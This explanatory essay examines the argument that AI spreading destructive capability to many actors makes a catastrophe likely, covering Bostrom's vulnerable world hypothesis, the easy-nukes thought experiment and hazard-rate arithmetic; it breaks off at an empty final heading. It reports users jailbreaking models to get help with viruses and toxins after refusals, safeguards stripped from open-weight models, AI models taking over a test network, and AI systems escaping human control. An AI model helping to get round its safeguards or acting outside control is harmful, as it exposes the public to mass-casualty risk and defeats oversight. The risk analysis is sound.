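# When many actors hold powerful AI: the chance that one of them causes a catastrophe

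## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence may give the means of mass killing to people who could never have developed them on their own. One argument about this danger concerns how many states, companies, groups and individuals come to have those means. Most of them will do no harm, but with enough of them over enough years, a very small chance that each one causes a disaster can add up to a large chance that one of them does. Writers applied this reasoning to genetic engineering and nanotechnology long before today's AI systems existed.

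In premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI makes great destructive power cheap. Acts that used to take a state programme or a team of specialists come to take far less skill, money and time.
2. The power spreads, and the number of actors who have it grows from a handful to thousands or more.
3. In any given year, each of these actors has some small chance of using the power to cause a catastrophe, or of losing control of it with the same result.
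4. These small chances accumulate, across actors and across years.
5. So a catastrophe becomes likely, unless something changes: how many actors have the power, how they behave, how much harm one act can do, or how well everybody else can prevent and contain it.

The step about accumulation is arithmetic, but the rest of the argument makes claims about the world that could be false. Tests of AI systems provide evidence about whether destructive power is becoming easier to obtain, but almost none about the chance that a given person would use it. The record of murder and terrorism is a better guide to that chance than any benchmark.

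The word "great" also matters to the argument because the conclusion is about catastrophes, so the power that becomes cheap has to be enough for one actor to cause one. If a million people had cheap lock picks, there would be a great many burglaries, but they would never add up to a catastrophe. The total risk also depends on who the new actors are. If the thousandth actor to gain the power is a well-inspected vaccine laboratory, it adds much less risk than a doomsday cult would.

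### Where the argument comes from

The computer scientist Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made an influential early version of the argument in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay for the magazine Wired. He wrote that nuclear weapons had required closely guarded information and raw materials that were effectively unavailable, and that biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale work. He thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so individuals and small groups could do what only states had been able to do. He called this prospect "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

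Joy worried about "accidents and abuses" together, so from the start the argument covered people who mean no harm. He also stressed self-replication, because an engineered organism can make more of itself, while a bomb goes off only once. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's in a 17-year bombing campaign. Joy remarked that the world was lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

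More than a quarter of a century later, nobody has carried out the kind of attack that Joy feared. Knowledge about genetics has spread enormously, so published knowledge seems to have been less sufficient for an attack than he expected. The AI version of the argument partly addresses this weakness. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, quotes Joy at length and concedes that making a biological weapon still takes an enormous amount of expertise. He fears that AI will supply that expertise by walking an ordinary person through a long process and helping whenever a step goes wrong. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes possible, but he thinks the risk becomes serious when added up over millions of people and a few years, since a motive for mass killing "only has to materialize once".

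Before Amodei, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that some level of technology may make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless policing and global governance change a great deal. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside applied this reasoning to AI in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They hold that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skills and access to make the pathogen, which they put at about 30,000, and that AI assistants could raise both the number and the risk by orders of magnitude. The risk would grow in proportion only if the newcomers were, on average, as dangerous as the 30,000. Amodei suspects they would be more dangerous, because people who earn a doctorate in virology tend to be stable and to have a lot to lose.

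By late 2026 the concern had spread well beyond the AI companies and their critics. Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026) write in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* that developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack, whether cyber, biological or chemical, as a credible concern. In October, Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons (EconoTimes, *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks*, 2026). Sella Nevo, who directs an AI and security centre at the research organisation RAND, says in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* that nobody knows which actor will first try to exploit AI's abilities in biology. The argument does not depend on knowing this, only on the number of actors being large enough.

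### Catastrophes, holders, misuse and accidents

Much of the disagreement about the argument arises because people use different thresholds for *catastrophe*. Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization is useful because it is definite. It requires an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

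A *holder* is a state, company, group or individual able to complete a destructive act, with or without help from AI. Access to a model is not enough, so a novice who gets a perfect laboratory protocol from a chatbot but ruins every culture is not a holder. Governments with working weapons programmes were holders before language models existed, and Hendrycks and colleagues count 15 countries that developed biological weapons in the twentieth century. There are far fewer holders than users. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Using that figure as the number of holders would produce a high but meaningless estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

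*Misuse* covers catastrophes that a holder intends, and *accident* covers those that a holder causes unintentionally, for example when a pathogen escapes from a laboratory or when an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) does serious damage that nobody asked for. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) counts both as misuse, by "malicious or incautious actors". Bengio and colleagues separate malicious use from malfunctions, and count loss of control over an AI system as a malfunction. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence so far of a malfunction in which an AI agent started a biological weapons project on its own initiative.

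Some cases combine misuse by one actor with a unilateral decision by another. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a research team that publishes an AI system with biological skills because it would speed up medicine, after which a stranger uses it to make a weapon. The stranger commits the misuse, but the team added to the number of holders, and it could do so even if every other team in the field thought publication unwise.

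That example depends on how a developer releases a model. An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called its parameters or "weights". The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes this file. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. The developer of a *model served with safeguards* keeps the file on its servers, and users send requests to the model. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run a second program to detect them, and close the accounts of people who keep making them. For instance, OpenAI says the public version of its GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter protections against high-risk cyber requests than the version government testers examined, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

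Such safeguards can fail. Amodei acknowledges that users can "jailbreak" any model, meaning trick it into answering requests it would normally refuse, so Anthropic also runs a separate filter for outputs related to biological weapons. For some models the filter makes up close to 5 percent of running costs, and no rule requires competitors to use one. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers had tried to use its Claude models for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. Some users got around the restrictions after an initial refusal, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*. Someone who steals a copy of a model's weights does not face these restrictions.

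### What AI systems could do in late 2026

The clearest recent evidence is on hacking. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network that its staff had hardened without deliberately leaving a way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none; GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's staff had switched off the models' safeguards and left out human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than planned. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, who warned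 against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported. The biological evidence is older and less clear. Bengio and colleagues record that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. According to Amodei, Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. EconoTimes reported that AISI has since found that models answer biology questions better than before but still struggle to design a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes) from start to finish.

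The claim that destructive power is getting cheap has much firmer support in hacking than in biology. For a few hundred dollars, a model can now carry out an attack that AISI had never before seen one complete, at least on a network that nobody is defending. In biology, somebody still has to do the laboratory work. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND reviewed transcripts of a 2025 trial in which novices did laboratory tasks with help from AI, and found that the models frequently gave them wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Lack of manual skill was apparently not the novices' only obstacle, and better models may remove the problem of wrong advice. Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and security at King's College London quoted by Digi24, sees the nearer danger in organisations that already have laboratories and trained staff, because AI amplifies existing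 expertise.

The hacking result also bears on who will have the power. AISI tested models without safeguards, and anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If the lag holds, which is uncertain, a freely downloadable model with similar skill would arrive between spring and early summer 2027.

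### Some attack, a catastrophe, or the end

People who debate the argument often treat three questions as one: whether some attack will happen, whether it will be catastrophic, and whether it will be existential. The evidence for each is very different.

Attackers are already using AI. The Jakarta Post lists the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department among recent targets. The British target was the Department for Work and Pensions, and TRT Haber reported that millions of benefit claimants still could not reach many of its online services on the fifth day. In India, police investigated a doctor and several others who had allegedly used chatbots in a plot to make the poison ricin, although it is unclear whether the chatbots' answers helped.

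None of this comes close to Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths. Amodei warns of a major biological attack with casualties "potentially in the millions or more", but even ten million deaths would be less than a hundredth of that number. Disease can reach the threshold, since Hendrycks and colleagues put the toll of the Black Death at 200 million, which they equate to four billion deaths today. But a group that wants a catastrophe can fall far short of causing one. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people when it released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, which Hendrycks and colleagues say it did to bring about the end of the world.

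An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the answers can be. If one AI-assisted attack a year, on average, kills somebody, and one in 10,000 such attacks reaches Bostrom's threshold, then a fatal attack within five years is almost certain, but the expected wait for a catastrophe is 10,000 years. A proponent would reply that the one-in-10,000 share will rise, because AI increases the damage each attacker can do as well as the number of attackers. That is a reasonable reply, but it is a separate claim and needs evidence that ransomware incidents, however many there are, cannot provide.

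Hendrycks and colleagues use "existential catastrophe" to mean one from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or a permanent dystopia. They think an engineered pandemic could be one. Amodei's example is "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules that nothing on Earth could digest, though he thinks only an AI system far more capable than those of early 2026 could greatly speed up the discovery of how to make it. Bostrom set his threshold lower because he was asking which dangers would justify drastic remedies such as much heavier surveillance. He thought that even people who are deeply suspicious of surveillance would accept more of it if nothing else could prevent occasional region-wide destruction.

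Barnett and Scher think the present course will probably lead to extinction, mainly through AI systems that far surpass people and escape human control. They describe the result of misuse as "catastrophic harm". The number of actors still matters on their view, because each developer of such systems could lose control of them.

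## The easy-nukes thought experiment and the conditions behind it

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are so hard to produce that only nine states had nuclear weapons when Bostrom published his paper in 2019. He regards this difficulty as luck. In the paper's central thought experiment, "easy nukes", anybody can set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object placed between two sheets of glass.

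### How the secret gets out

Bostrom's thought experiment begins with real events. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful atomic energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In Bostrom's version he also realises that a battery and some glass would be enough to make a nuclear bomb. He has to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. Before long, any inventive science student could work it out.

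Szilard then recruits Albert Einstein, and the two write to President Roosevelt, as they did in reality. In the thought experiment, the government responds by banning nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, but it cannot explain the ban without revealing the secret. Universities close their physics departments, and the students who have to leave speculate about the reason. Some guess correctly, and a few of those tell friends to impress them. Someone who thinks the ban is wrong publishes the secret on principle. Laboratory staff reveal it by accident, spies carry it abroad, and foreign scientists discover it independently.

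The remaining option is to control the ingredients, and Bostrom thinks governments would find the will to try once a few cities had been destroyed. They could ban glass-making and seize batteries, but civilization cannot do without metal, broken glass would remain for a long time, and some people would have hidden what they needed. In his optimistic version, attackers destroy many cities, the survivors live without electricity or glass, and the authorities execute people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can put a bomb together. People would still remember the recipe, so the danger would return as soon as somebody made sheet glass and generators again.

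### Why hundreds of people would each destroy a city

One person with an easy bomb could not devastate civilization, because building hundreds of bombs and carrying them to hundreds of cities without getting caught would still be extremely difficult. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on hundreds of people each destroying at least one city, without needing to coordinate or know of each other. He says this almost follows from the law of large numbers, the principle that in a large group, the share of people who do something is close to the average chance that any one of them does it. If a randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to destroy a city, a population of billions contains many who want to. He mentions hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity as motives, and he expects the first attack to give other people the idea.

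He calls the people who would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them the "apocalyptic residual", and he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it. In a world of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If each bomb killed a million, it would take 1,200 bombs to reach his threshold of 1.2 billion deaths, so about one in seven of the 8,000 would have to set one off. A large enough collapse in world GDP would also meet his threshold, and might well come sooner.

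The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. At one in a billion, there would be eight such people, and civilization would probably survive the loss of eight cities. Bostrom notes that criminal hackers already cause damage for similar motives, though he concedes that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would hack. Evidence from actual killers and terrorists is a better basis for an estimate.

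The residual can also grow or shrink, as Ćirković points out in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He thinks totalitarian regimes and ideologies push a significant part of it into radicalism. He names this effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence about how often this happens, but if he is right, a government that became more repressive to stop attackers could produce more of them.

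### The hypothesis and the three conditions

Bostrom generalises from this story by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will eventually acquire capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". According to the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, an early expression of the idea is arguably a speech that Bertrand Russell gave to the House of Lords in 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

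The semi-anarchic default condition is a world order with three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly where their vital security interests are involved.
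- **Diverse motivations.** A large population of actors has the usual human range of motives. Many of them are self-interested, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

These conditions are matters of degree. For example, well-run states try to prevent murder, but some murders still happen. Changing one condition at a time shows how much the easy-nukes thought experiment depends on it.

If every state could detect and stop anyone who began to assemble a bomb, nearly all attackers would fail, even though everybody knew the recipe and owned the parts. According to Bostrom, how well this works depends on how long the act takes, how visible it is, and whether police can tell it apart from innocent behaviour. Someone handling a battery and a pane of glass at home would be very hard to catch. Governments would also keep bombs of their own, and a single state that refused to monitor its citizens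 could shelter bombers who threatened everybody else.

If states could instead make and enforce binding agreements, but their police were no better than today's, the ban on nuclear physics would apply in every country and no government would build an arsenal. That might delay the spread of the secret, but it would do little to stop a lone bomber who already had it, so cities would still be destroyed.

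Removing the diversity of motives would end deliberate attacks only if nobody still wanted to carry one out. Reducing the number of people who do, the apocalyptic residual, helps little. Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut the risk from technologies of this kind by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows in advance how many attackers it would take to cause devastation with a new technology. If each attacker could kill a million people, it would take 1,200 of them to reach his threshold, and if each could kill a billion, it would take two. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in each order of magnitude from one to a thousand, halving the residual prevents a catastrophe only when that number lies between the residual's new size and its old one. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 10 percent of the three-order range. Spreading the uncertainty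 over six orders of magnitude gives 5 percent.

### How easy and how destructive

Bostrom classes easy nukes as a "Type-1 vulnerability", a technology so destructive and easy to use that, under the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. He varies the thought experiment to illustrate that a technology can qualify by being either extremely easy to use and moderately harmful or moderately easy to use and extremely harmful.

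| Scenario | What an attack takes | What one attack produces | Type-1 vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy nukes | Anyone, one afternoon at the kitchen sink | A portable thermonuclear bomb | Definitely |
| Moderately easy nukes | Five semi-skilled people, one year | One bulky bomb of a few kilotons | Perhaps not |
| Moderately easy bio-doom | Five semi-skilled people, one year | A biological agent that kills billions from one release | Yes |

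With moderately easy nukes, he thinks the great majority of cities might escape, although a well-funded group such as Aum Shinrikyo in 1995 or al-Qaeda in 2001 would be much more dangerous than it was. Both groups tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. With moderately easy bio-doom, a single group has to succeed only once, and he expects civilization to fall within a few years. The effort and the attackers are the same in both scenarios, so the outcomes differ only because one success can destroy more in the second.

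Evidence that AI makes an attack easier therefore covers only half of the definition. In biology, making an attack even slightly easier could be enough if a single release could kill billions.

### The other types, and which of them AI could produce

In Type-1 vulnerabilities, a great many actors hold a destructive technology and a tiny share of them have very unusual motives. In Bostrom's Type-2a, a few powerful actors with ordinary motives have a strong incentive to do something devastating. His example, "safe first strike", starts from the Cold War, when the two superpowers held 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak. Neither could count on destroying the other's missile submarines, so an attacker had to expect retaliation. Bostrom then supposes a technology that makes submarines easy to track, in a world where nobody can detect a missile launch. Whoever struck first would be relatively unharmed,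 and each side would know that the other knew this. If only one state in a million would use this power, there would be little alarm about a handful of states having it, but fear could drive normal leaders to use it.

In Type-2b, a great many people each gain by doing something slightly harmful, and the total harm is devastating. The example is a planet whose climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real Earth's, so that ordinary emissions warm it by 15 or 20 degrees, although no single actor could devastate it.

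In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden danger, and even people who were fully coordinated and reasonably careful would go ahead with it. Disaster requires neither ill will nor bad incentives. Bostrom imagines a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into "strange matter". He thinks this extremely unlikely, but expert calculations do go wrong. The Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6, because scientists had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. In 1942, Edward Teller had wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the calculations that ruled this out happened to be correct.

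AI could plausibly produce at least three of the four types. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes a Type-1 route, in which AI capabilities and cheap, accessible gene synthesis allow small groups or even individuals to make devastating biological weapons. Bostrom gives a Type-2a case in a note, a race towards machine superintelligence in which the leading developer must either launch its system before it is safe or lose its lead to somebody willing to take greater risks. A Type-0 case would be an AI system that every developer, under no competitive pressure, had wrongly judged to be safe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, similarly attributes possible mass harm from dangerous AI capabilities to malicious people, misaligned AI systems or failures in the systems. Type-2b is the hardest to imagine at full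 scale. The closest example is in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, where Nielsen (2023) compares AI-generated misinformation to pollution and suggests taxing it, but that harm is nowhere near the devastation of civilization.

The argument about many holders mostly concerns Type-1 vulnerabilities. Reducing the number of holders would not remove a Type-2a race, which needs only two competitors. But the two types can make each other worse. Barnett and Scher point out that an AI system with no direct use as a weapon can be dangerous to spread if it helps with AI research, because it increases the number of frontier developers, which makes a coordinated pause harder to arrange.

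### Has destruction been getting easier?

The economist Robin Hanson replied to a draft of the paper in a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He accepted that Bostrom does not claim the world is vulnerable, but doubted the claim by people in the technology industry that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He had yet to see anyone produce a data series showing such a trend for any of these. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, whom Bostrom thanks for comments. Sandberg had plotted an index of weapon lethality and found an accelerating rise up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal, and the heavier weapons needed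 large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

This is a good reply to anyone who says the danger has been rising steadily. It bears less on the hypothesis itself, because a technology like easy nukes would raise the danger suddenly, and experts may not foresee it. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy, said, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Still, centuries of invention without a clear gain for small actors are some evidence that black balls are rare.

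Sandberg's comparison of costs also assumes that attackers pay for what they use, but a reader of Hanson's post objected that thieves do not. Similarly, attackers could avoid the high cost of training a leading AI model by copying one that its developer has published, which costs next to nothing.

### Could a real technology resemble easy nukes?

Nuclear weapons are closer to the thought experiment than their history suggests. Nielsen calculates that a B83 thermonuclear bomb costs only about $8,000 per kiloton of explosive energy, while the same amount of energy as electricity would cost about $50,000. He also recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, thought a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to build for somebody who had the plutonium. So the main protection is that fissile material is scarce and guarded, and an AI system that explains bomb design does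 not change that. Such help would matter more in fields where the materials are cheap and widely sold, such as parts of biology, or where no materials are needed, as in hacking.

Readers also questioned the urn analogy in the online discussion of Bostrom's draft of *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. One rejected it, arguing that every ball is grey because people understand the precursors of a technology before it arrives and adapt law and policing to it, as they have with existing weapons. The claim about grey balls is a prediction, and past success in adapting to weapons supports it only as far as future weapons resemble past ones. Another reader kept the analogy but proposed that drawing a white ball can lighten the balls still in the urn, as a century of medical progress has lowered the risk of a human-caused pandemic. This fits Bostrom's argument, since he calls for protective technologies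 to come before dangerous ones and says that a vulnerability ends once people can affordably stop the damage.

Nielsen uses an imaginary planet to illustrate why people might not see a black ball coming. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, and its sand is magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But if they learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, they could light the sand. Burning magnesium gets hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, so the fire would feed itself and spread across the planet. Before that, anyone who predicted it would have seemed absurd. The example shows that such a trap is possible somewhere, but it isn't evidence that the Earth has one.

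He also argues that humanity's survival so far does not show that easy nukes are impossible. It may rule out disasters that random processes would have caused by now, but those processes have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while engineers who understand a subject can deliberately seek out the dangerous ones.

### Is the hypothesis true by definition?

A Type-1 vulnerability is by definition a technology that makes devastation extremely likely, so none can turn out to be harmless. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argued that good vaccines or protective equipment could stop an engineered pandemic, so worldwide surveillance would be necessary only if the definition "trivially assumes" it. A commenter on the essay replied that this assumption is what makes a technology a black ball, since a pathogen that masks could stop would not count as one.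 Both points are correct. The definition causes no confusion as long as people remember that it doesn't show which technologies, if any, fit it. The hypothesis is the further claim that at least one does and that people will reach it, and that could be false.

The word "sufficiently" is a bigger problem because it makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If a civilization survived a dangerous technology by using strict controls, a defender of the hypothesis could always say that the civilization had sufficiently left the default condition. Only a technologically mature civilization that had flourished with weak controls would clearly count against the hypothesis, and we know of no such civilization.

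Ćirković thinks the premise that "technological development continues" makes Bostrom's argument circular, because Bostrom treats development as close to a random draw, which is already a kind of anarchy, and then concludes that anarchy is dangerous. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies and their links first, so that people can find the dangerous ones, Bostrom's "black balls", and leave them undeveloped. He compares this to a car mechanic, who can find a fault among thousands of parts by using a mental map of what they do. But mechanics learn from cars that have broken down, and nobody has seen a civilization like ours destroy itself. The search is also dangerous. Nielsen thinks that merely knowing a "recipe for ruin" exists may get someone most of the way to producing it, and he admits to feeling a scientific temptation to look for one.

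### Collapse without an attacker

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim argues that the vulnerable world hypothesis could be true even if the urn contained no black ball. Useful technologies come to depend on each other, and a system that needs all its parts is more likely to fail than any single part. Older farms needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and could often borrow from the neighbours. Modern farms need satellites, specialised chips and remote servers. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory, which the tsunami had shut down. Manheim hypothesises that if technology develops indefinitely, this fragility will grow until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

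Manheim acknowledges that his argument depends on several conditions. New technology must keep favouring efficiency over resilience in at least one critical system, resources must not become so abundant that resilience is easy to provide, and weaknesses must stay hard to find. Collapse also requires that people cannot return to simpler systems, that failures are rare enough for complexity to build up between them, and that failures spread or happen together. Manheim says the hypothesis fails if any of the assumptions about growing fragility is false, and he concedes that computer networks are robust because engineers designed them to be. His scenario matters here because it involves no apocalyptic residual, so better policing and gentler motives, which would have saved the cities in the easy-nukes story, would not prevent it.

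Bostrom calls it an open question whether the world is vulnerable, but says that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. Nielsen describes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such ruinous capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are. He says he implicitly believed this for most of his life but now has doubts, and he sees a range of positions between the two hypotheses.

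## The chance that at least one holder acts

The arithmetic of how small chances accumulate is the same whether or not Bostrom's hypothesis is true. The basic calculation uses the number of holders N, the yearly chance p that a given holder causes a catastrophe, and the number of years t.

### The formula

With a single holder, a year passes without a catastrophe with probability 1 − p. Suppose a second holder has the same p and neither affects the other. The year is safe only if both get through it, which has probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). With N holders the probability is (1 − p)^N, and if N and p stay the same, every further year multiplies it by the same factor again. So:

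Chance of no catastrophe in t years = (1 − p)^(Nt)

The exponent is the number of holder-years. A thousand holders over one year and ten holders over a century both come to 1,000 holder-years, so they carry the same risk.

When p is small, 1 − p is almost exactly e^(−p), where e is about 2.718. The chance of no catastrophe is then about e^(−Npt), and the chance of at least one is about 1 − e^(−Npt). The product Np is the hazard rate, the expected number of catastrophes per year.

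For example, 1,000 holders with a p of one in 100,000 give a hazard rate of 0.01, or one catastrophe per century on average. Over 50 years the expected number is 0.5, but the chance of at least one is only 39 percent, because some 50-year periods would contain two or more. The difference grows with the hazard rate. A million holders with a p of one in a million would cause one catastrophe a year on average, yet 37 percent of years would pass without any.

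The median waiting time is the time by which the chance of a catastrophe reaches one half. Setting e^(−Npt) equal to one half gives t = 0.693/(Np), or about 0.7 divided by the hazard rate. This table gives the median wait for several values of N and p, with the chance of a catastrophe within 50 years in brackets.

| Holders (N) | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1 million | p = 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
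| 10 | 690 years (5%) | 69,000 years (0.05%) | 6.9 million years (0.0005%) |
| 1,000 | 6.9 years (99%) | 690 years (5%) | 69,000 years (0.05%) |
| 100,000 | 25 days (nearly 100%) | 6.9 years (99%) | 690 years (5%) |

The same values recur along the diagonals because only the product Np matters. Ten governments that each had a one-in-10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe would together pose the same risk as 100,000 people who each had a one-in-100-million chance. So the risk can't be judged from N alone. If both groups existed, their hazard rates would add, and the median wait for a catastrophe would fall from 690 years to about 350.

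Even with a median wait of 690 years, the chance of a catastrophe within the first 50 years is 5 percent, and the first catastrophe is more likely to come in the first year than in any later one. If the hazard rate is constant, a long quiet period neither reduces the danger nor makes an attack "due", and a civilization that has survived 690 years still faces a median wait of another 690.

Solving the formula for p also shows how dangerous holders would have to be to justify a given worry. Amodei is concerned about the risk across millions of people over a few years. With a million holders and five years, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe requires a p of about one in 47 million. That threshold seems low, but it assumes a million holders of powerful AI, not a million chatbot users.

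All this assumes that the holders are independent and equally dangerous and that p is known, none of which is quite true in practice. It also assumes that one act is enough to cause a catastrophe, which is true of Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" but not of his "easy nukes".

### Two models of how long civilizations last

The boldest uses of this reasoning are attempts to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that astronomers have found no sign of extraterrestrial civilizations although the galaxy seems to have had plenty of room and time for them. Cooper (2013), in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, proposed that the missing civilizations killed themselves. He argued that any species able to build spacecraft has computers good enough to work out its own genetic chemistry, and will do so almost immediately. Then some individual uses this knowledge to design a pathogen that kills everyone.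 The explanation requires no war or general madness, because one such individual is enough and a large enough population is likely to contain one.

Cooper thinks this happens to every spacefaring community. That is a very strong claim, and its truth depends on how many individuals have the ability and how often one of them would use it. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2019) offered a model with only these two parameters. He wanted to estimate how long a civilization that sends out signals lasts. This is the term L in the Drake equation, which astronomers use to estimate how many such civilizations there are in the galaxy.

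In the model, an entity is any actor, even a single person, with the means to end the civilization. The number of entities corresponds to N, and the second parameter, which describes the civilization's psychology and social conditions, corresponds to p. Ending the civilization is a stricter threshold than Bostrom's, because a world that had lost 15 percent of its people could still have radio telescopes.

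Sotos shows that the average survival time, L, is less than 1/(Np). L is the area under the curve (1 − p)^(Nt), which is 1 divided by −N ln(1 − p), and −ln(1 − p) is always slightly larger than p. The average is about 1.44 times the median because a few civilizations last a very long time by chance.

The number of people able to end civilization is unknown and may now be zero. Sotos therefore used the 179,765 people with genetics publications in the biomedical index PubMed as a stand-in for those who would have the means if biotechnology became powerful enough. If p is one in 100 million per year, the median survival time is about 390 years. If p is one in 10 million, it is about 39 years.

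Sotos describes values of this kind as optimistic, and a p of one in 100 million does seem to assume the best of human nature. That value would roughly follow if one author in a million belonged to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual and each of those had a 1 percent chance per year of succeeding. But both of those figures are also guesses, and a count of publications can't be used to estimate how many geneticists want to end the world.

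The stand-in for N is far too high as an estimate of today's holders, because writing a paper on genetics does not show that somebody could make a pandemic pathogen, let alone one that ended civilization. It could be too low as an estimate of future holders, since it leaves out students, technicians and company scientists who do not publish, and anyone whom AI might help to do the work without such training. Replacing it with the 30,000 potential pathogen-makers that Hendrycks and colleagues count, and keeping Sotos's lower p, raises the median from 390 years to about 2,300. The two counts are meant to measure similar groups of people, but they differ by a factor of six.

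So the medians are best read as conditional. If something like 180,000 people had the power to end civilization, and each had even a one-in-100-million chance per year of using it, there would be a 16 percent chance that civilization ended within a century. To keep that chance below 1 percent, p, the annual chance per person, would have to be below about one in 1.8 billion, which is too low for any ordinary screening programme to verify. This result is useful even to someone who doubts that so many people will ever have this power, because it shows how well-behaved such a group would have to be.

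### When the number of holders grows

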